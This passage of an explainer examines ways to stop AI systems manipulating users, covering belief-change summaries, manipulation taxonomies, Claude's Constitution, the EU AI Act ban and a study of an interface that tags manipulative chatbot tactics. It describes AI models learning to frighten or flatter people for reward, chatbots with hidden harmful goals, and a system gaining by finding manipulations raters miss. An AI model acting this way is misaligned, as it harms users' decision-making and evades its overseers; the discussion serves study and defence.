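The critic also describes a way to keep changes in a person from affecting the system's reward. The developer uses each round of human feedback to train a new model from scratch, never to update the model that talked to the raters. That model isn't rewarded for changing the raters' beliefs, because their later ratings train its successor. Anthropic once trained assistants this way for other reasons. However, replies that win raters over through flattery or fear still get high ratings, and the new model learns to write similar ones. The health app can't use this method, because a booking is feedback from the person the app has just influenced.

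### Asking people before they hear the argument

Another of the critic's proposals lets people judge a change in their beliefs before it happens. A model writes a short summary of the change that an AI's argument is supposed to produce. The person reads the summary first, and skips the argument if they don't want that change. The proposal assumes that reading about a change in belief affects people less than reading the argument for it. For example, someone who sees a friend's politics become more extreme after the friend reads certain articles won't usually adopt the friend's views without reading the articles too. The critic expects the extra step to roughly double the time people spend on each argument.

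This approach is attractive because people apply their own standards, so nobody needs a theory of fear or bias. But the summary describes only an argument's effect on the reader and leaves out how the argument produces it. An accurate summary of either the statistics or the frightening story would be that the message is likely to make the reader keener on screening. To help the reader choose between them, the summary would have to add that the story works by frightening people. The model that writes the summaries would then have to separate fear from evidence, and would face the same difficulties as before.

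People may also reject beneficial changes. Someone who firmly believes a conspiracy theory would probably skip a conversation after reading that it is expected to make them doubt the theory. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, such conversations reduced belief mainly through facts, so this review would have blocked influence that the split objective allows.

This works only if the summary is honest. If the app writes its own summaries and earns reward when users go on to read the message and book, training will favour summaries that sound harmless. A separate model that isn't rewarded for bookings would be safer. Training one seems harder than training a model to summarise books, though the critic thinks the two should be about equally hard. Anyone can check a book summary against the book, but a message needn't contain the purpose behind it. In Gorin's example, a would-be liar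 gives a friend sound advice. A summary of that advice would list only true and useful beliefs, so the friend would have no reason to refuse it.

### Rules about messages

A developer can instead inspect what the system writes. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, list six mechanisms to look for. (Tom Everitt, whose remark about bypassing deliberation suggested the split graph, is one of them.) The mechanisms are:

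- trust and rapport, for example through flattery or mirroring
- anthropomorphism, such as simulated feelings
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency
- manipulative strategies, including threats, scapegoating and fearmongering
- changes to how a choice is presented, such as anchors, defaults, framing and cherry-picking.

The last group includes cherry-picking, which the evidence path does not block. But a rater can recognise it only by knowing what the system left out.

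Most items on the list aren't wrong in themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation alone, and think that someone giving reasons may even have a duty to suit them to the listener. But a system can also use personalisation to find anxious people and frighten them. Rapport makes people more receptive to both good and bad arguments. A rater can therefore use the list to spot possible manipulation, but needs a definition to decide whether an output is manipulative. The definition covers outputs that are likely to influence people by exploiting biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

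A rater can't apply this definition by reading the text alone. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a sound argument in technical language its audience can't follow is closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion, so the same words can be acceptable for one reader and not another. They also concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming a client about their body. Counting suspicious cues doesn't solve the problem either, because more than tripling them had no detectable effect on policy opinions in Google DeepMind's experiments.

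A rule on messages also leaves the incentive to manipulate in place. Suppose the health app earns reward for bookings and loses 0.5 whenever a rater catches it using fear. If the rater catches the frightening story with probability $p$, the story scores $0.6-0.5p$ on average and the statistics score 0.5. The statistics score higher only if $p$ is above 0.2, so the app gains by finding versions of the story that the rater usually misses. The split objective gives no credit for fear, however the story is worded, provided that the graph is right.

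Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which relies more on judgement than on a list. Claude may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest if the appeal is "accurate and relevant", which is close to blocking only incidental or excessive fear. In the flood example, this rule would allow a frightening reading from the river gauge but not the ominous music. It might allow the photograph in a deadly flood and exclude it in a shallow one. Claude needs to know about the flood to apply the rule, but the rule has a real advantage over the split objective because nobody needs a formula for how fear affects a resident's decision.

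The rest of the wording brings back the split between reason and bias. Claude must not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and Anthropic describes manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's "rational agency", which is very similar to Everitt's gloss. Anthropic doesn't specify which means are illegitimate. It acknowledges that the question can be ethically complicated, and wants Claude to answer it by drawing on its understanding of human ethics. The split then depends on a trained model's judgement, which can take account of context but is harder to inspect than a graph.

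As a rule of thumb, Anthropic also treats it as a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. Unlike the split objective, this test takes the sender's purpose into account. The friend of Gorin's would-be liar would be upset to learn why the advice was so good, and the voters whose candidate hid her climate plans might be upset too. But the test works only if the system can recognise what it is doing. A model trained to raise booking rates might write frightening stories only because similar stories earned reward, with no plan it could disclose.

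### What the law adds

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions for a breach. First, someone markets or uses an AI system. Second, the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, these techniques distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would. Fourth, this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

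The ban can apply even if people notice the influence but can't resist it, and even if no one intended to manipulate them, as when a system picks up the technique in training. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which learned to encourage gullible users' worst impulses, could be an example of the second case.

The condition about harm decides many cases. The European Commission gives background sound that makes people more anxious as an example of a manipulative technique. The flood app's ominous music fits that description, but it isn't illegal under this article if it only gets residents out of danger. The frightening story about screening would usually be legal for the same reason, and so would a companion app's plea that keeps someone talking for another minute. A court can assess financial loss or injury without a theory of the mind, and many manipulative messages cause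 neither.

When harm does occur, the court has to consider how it came about. The technique must have impaired the person's ability to decide, and the impairment must have changed the decision. In mediation analysis, this is an indirect effect. Courts need less precision than a training objective requires, because they consider one case at a time, don't have to score every message, and the Commission asks only for a plausible causal link. But a person who loses their savings after hearing 25 claims from a chatbot may have been misled, overwhelmed or persuaded, and the court has to decide which.

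The wording leaves that question open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a commentary on the draft law, proposes that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and no manipulation. The last requirement makes the test circular, because the court was asking whether the decision was informed to find out whether there was manipulation.

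According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, authorities will ask whether a system is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targets. This test could miss a chatbot that exploits 2% of its users and treats the rest properly, unless the authority identifies that 2% as the target group. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also warns that the average consumer may be a poor guide when a system personalises its messages. It describes the threshold for the ban as high and partly subjective, and reports that emotional appeals fall outside the ban if the system is transparent and gives accurate information, which resembles Anthropic's rule.

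### Showing users the tactics

Users could do some of this work themselves if they knew what a chatbot was doing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. In the study, 488 American adults chose a topic, such as managing money, and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing people towards risky financial decisions.

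About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted them after the third reply to warn that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of how it might affect them, and the hidden incentive it might serve.

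Participants rated, from 0 to 100, a belief the chatbot was trying to promote, before and after talking to it. The rating rose by 15.3 points in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM. After accounting for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This is a large reduction for a tool that didn't tell people how to respond. Most didn't confront the chatbot, and fewer than one message in 20 challenged its motives.

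The experiment doesn't show which information helped people, because Smith and colleagues tested the features only together and acknowledge that they can't separate their effects. The tags divide influence into kinds of psychological pressure, much as the split graph does, but people also learned about the chatbot's hidden incentive. Disclosing that incentive requires no theory of the user's mind, because it is a fact about the chatbot. If the incentive alone produced most of the benefit, a developer could protect people without classifying tactics.

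The tests of DISARM didn't include an honest chatbot, so DISARM may have made people more distrustful in general without making them better at recognising bad advice. In the conspiracy experiments, warning people that an AI would try to change their minds didn't make its factual arguments much less persuasive. This gives some hope that people can be wary and still respond to evidence, but a single warning is much milder than repeated tags that describe a chatbot as manipulative.

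The difference matters because a real detector would sometimes flag honest advice as manipulative. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 40 manipulative conversations and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of its warnings would be false alarms.

Even that detector is much better than what Smith and colleagues could build. For DISARM, they had the chatbot choose a tactic and an incentive before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed those choices instead of detecting tactics from the conversation. A company wouldn't have such a plan from somebody else's chatbot, and a system that had learned to manipulate people from its rewards might not write one.

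The researchers had first tried to identify tactics and incentives from the text. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, and the model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. A developer who used such labels would be training a system on one person's view of where reasoning ends and pressure begins. People can at least dispute a label on a single reply, but a misplaced arrow in a causal graph can distort the score of every message.
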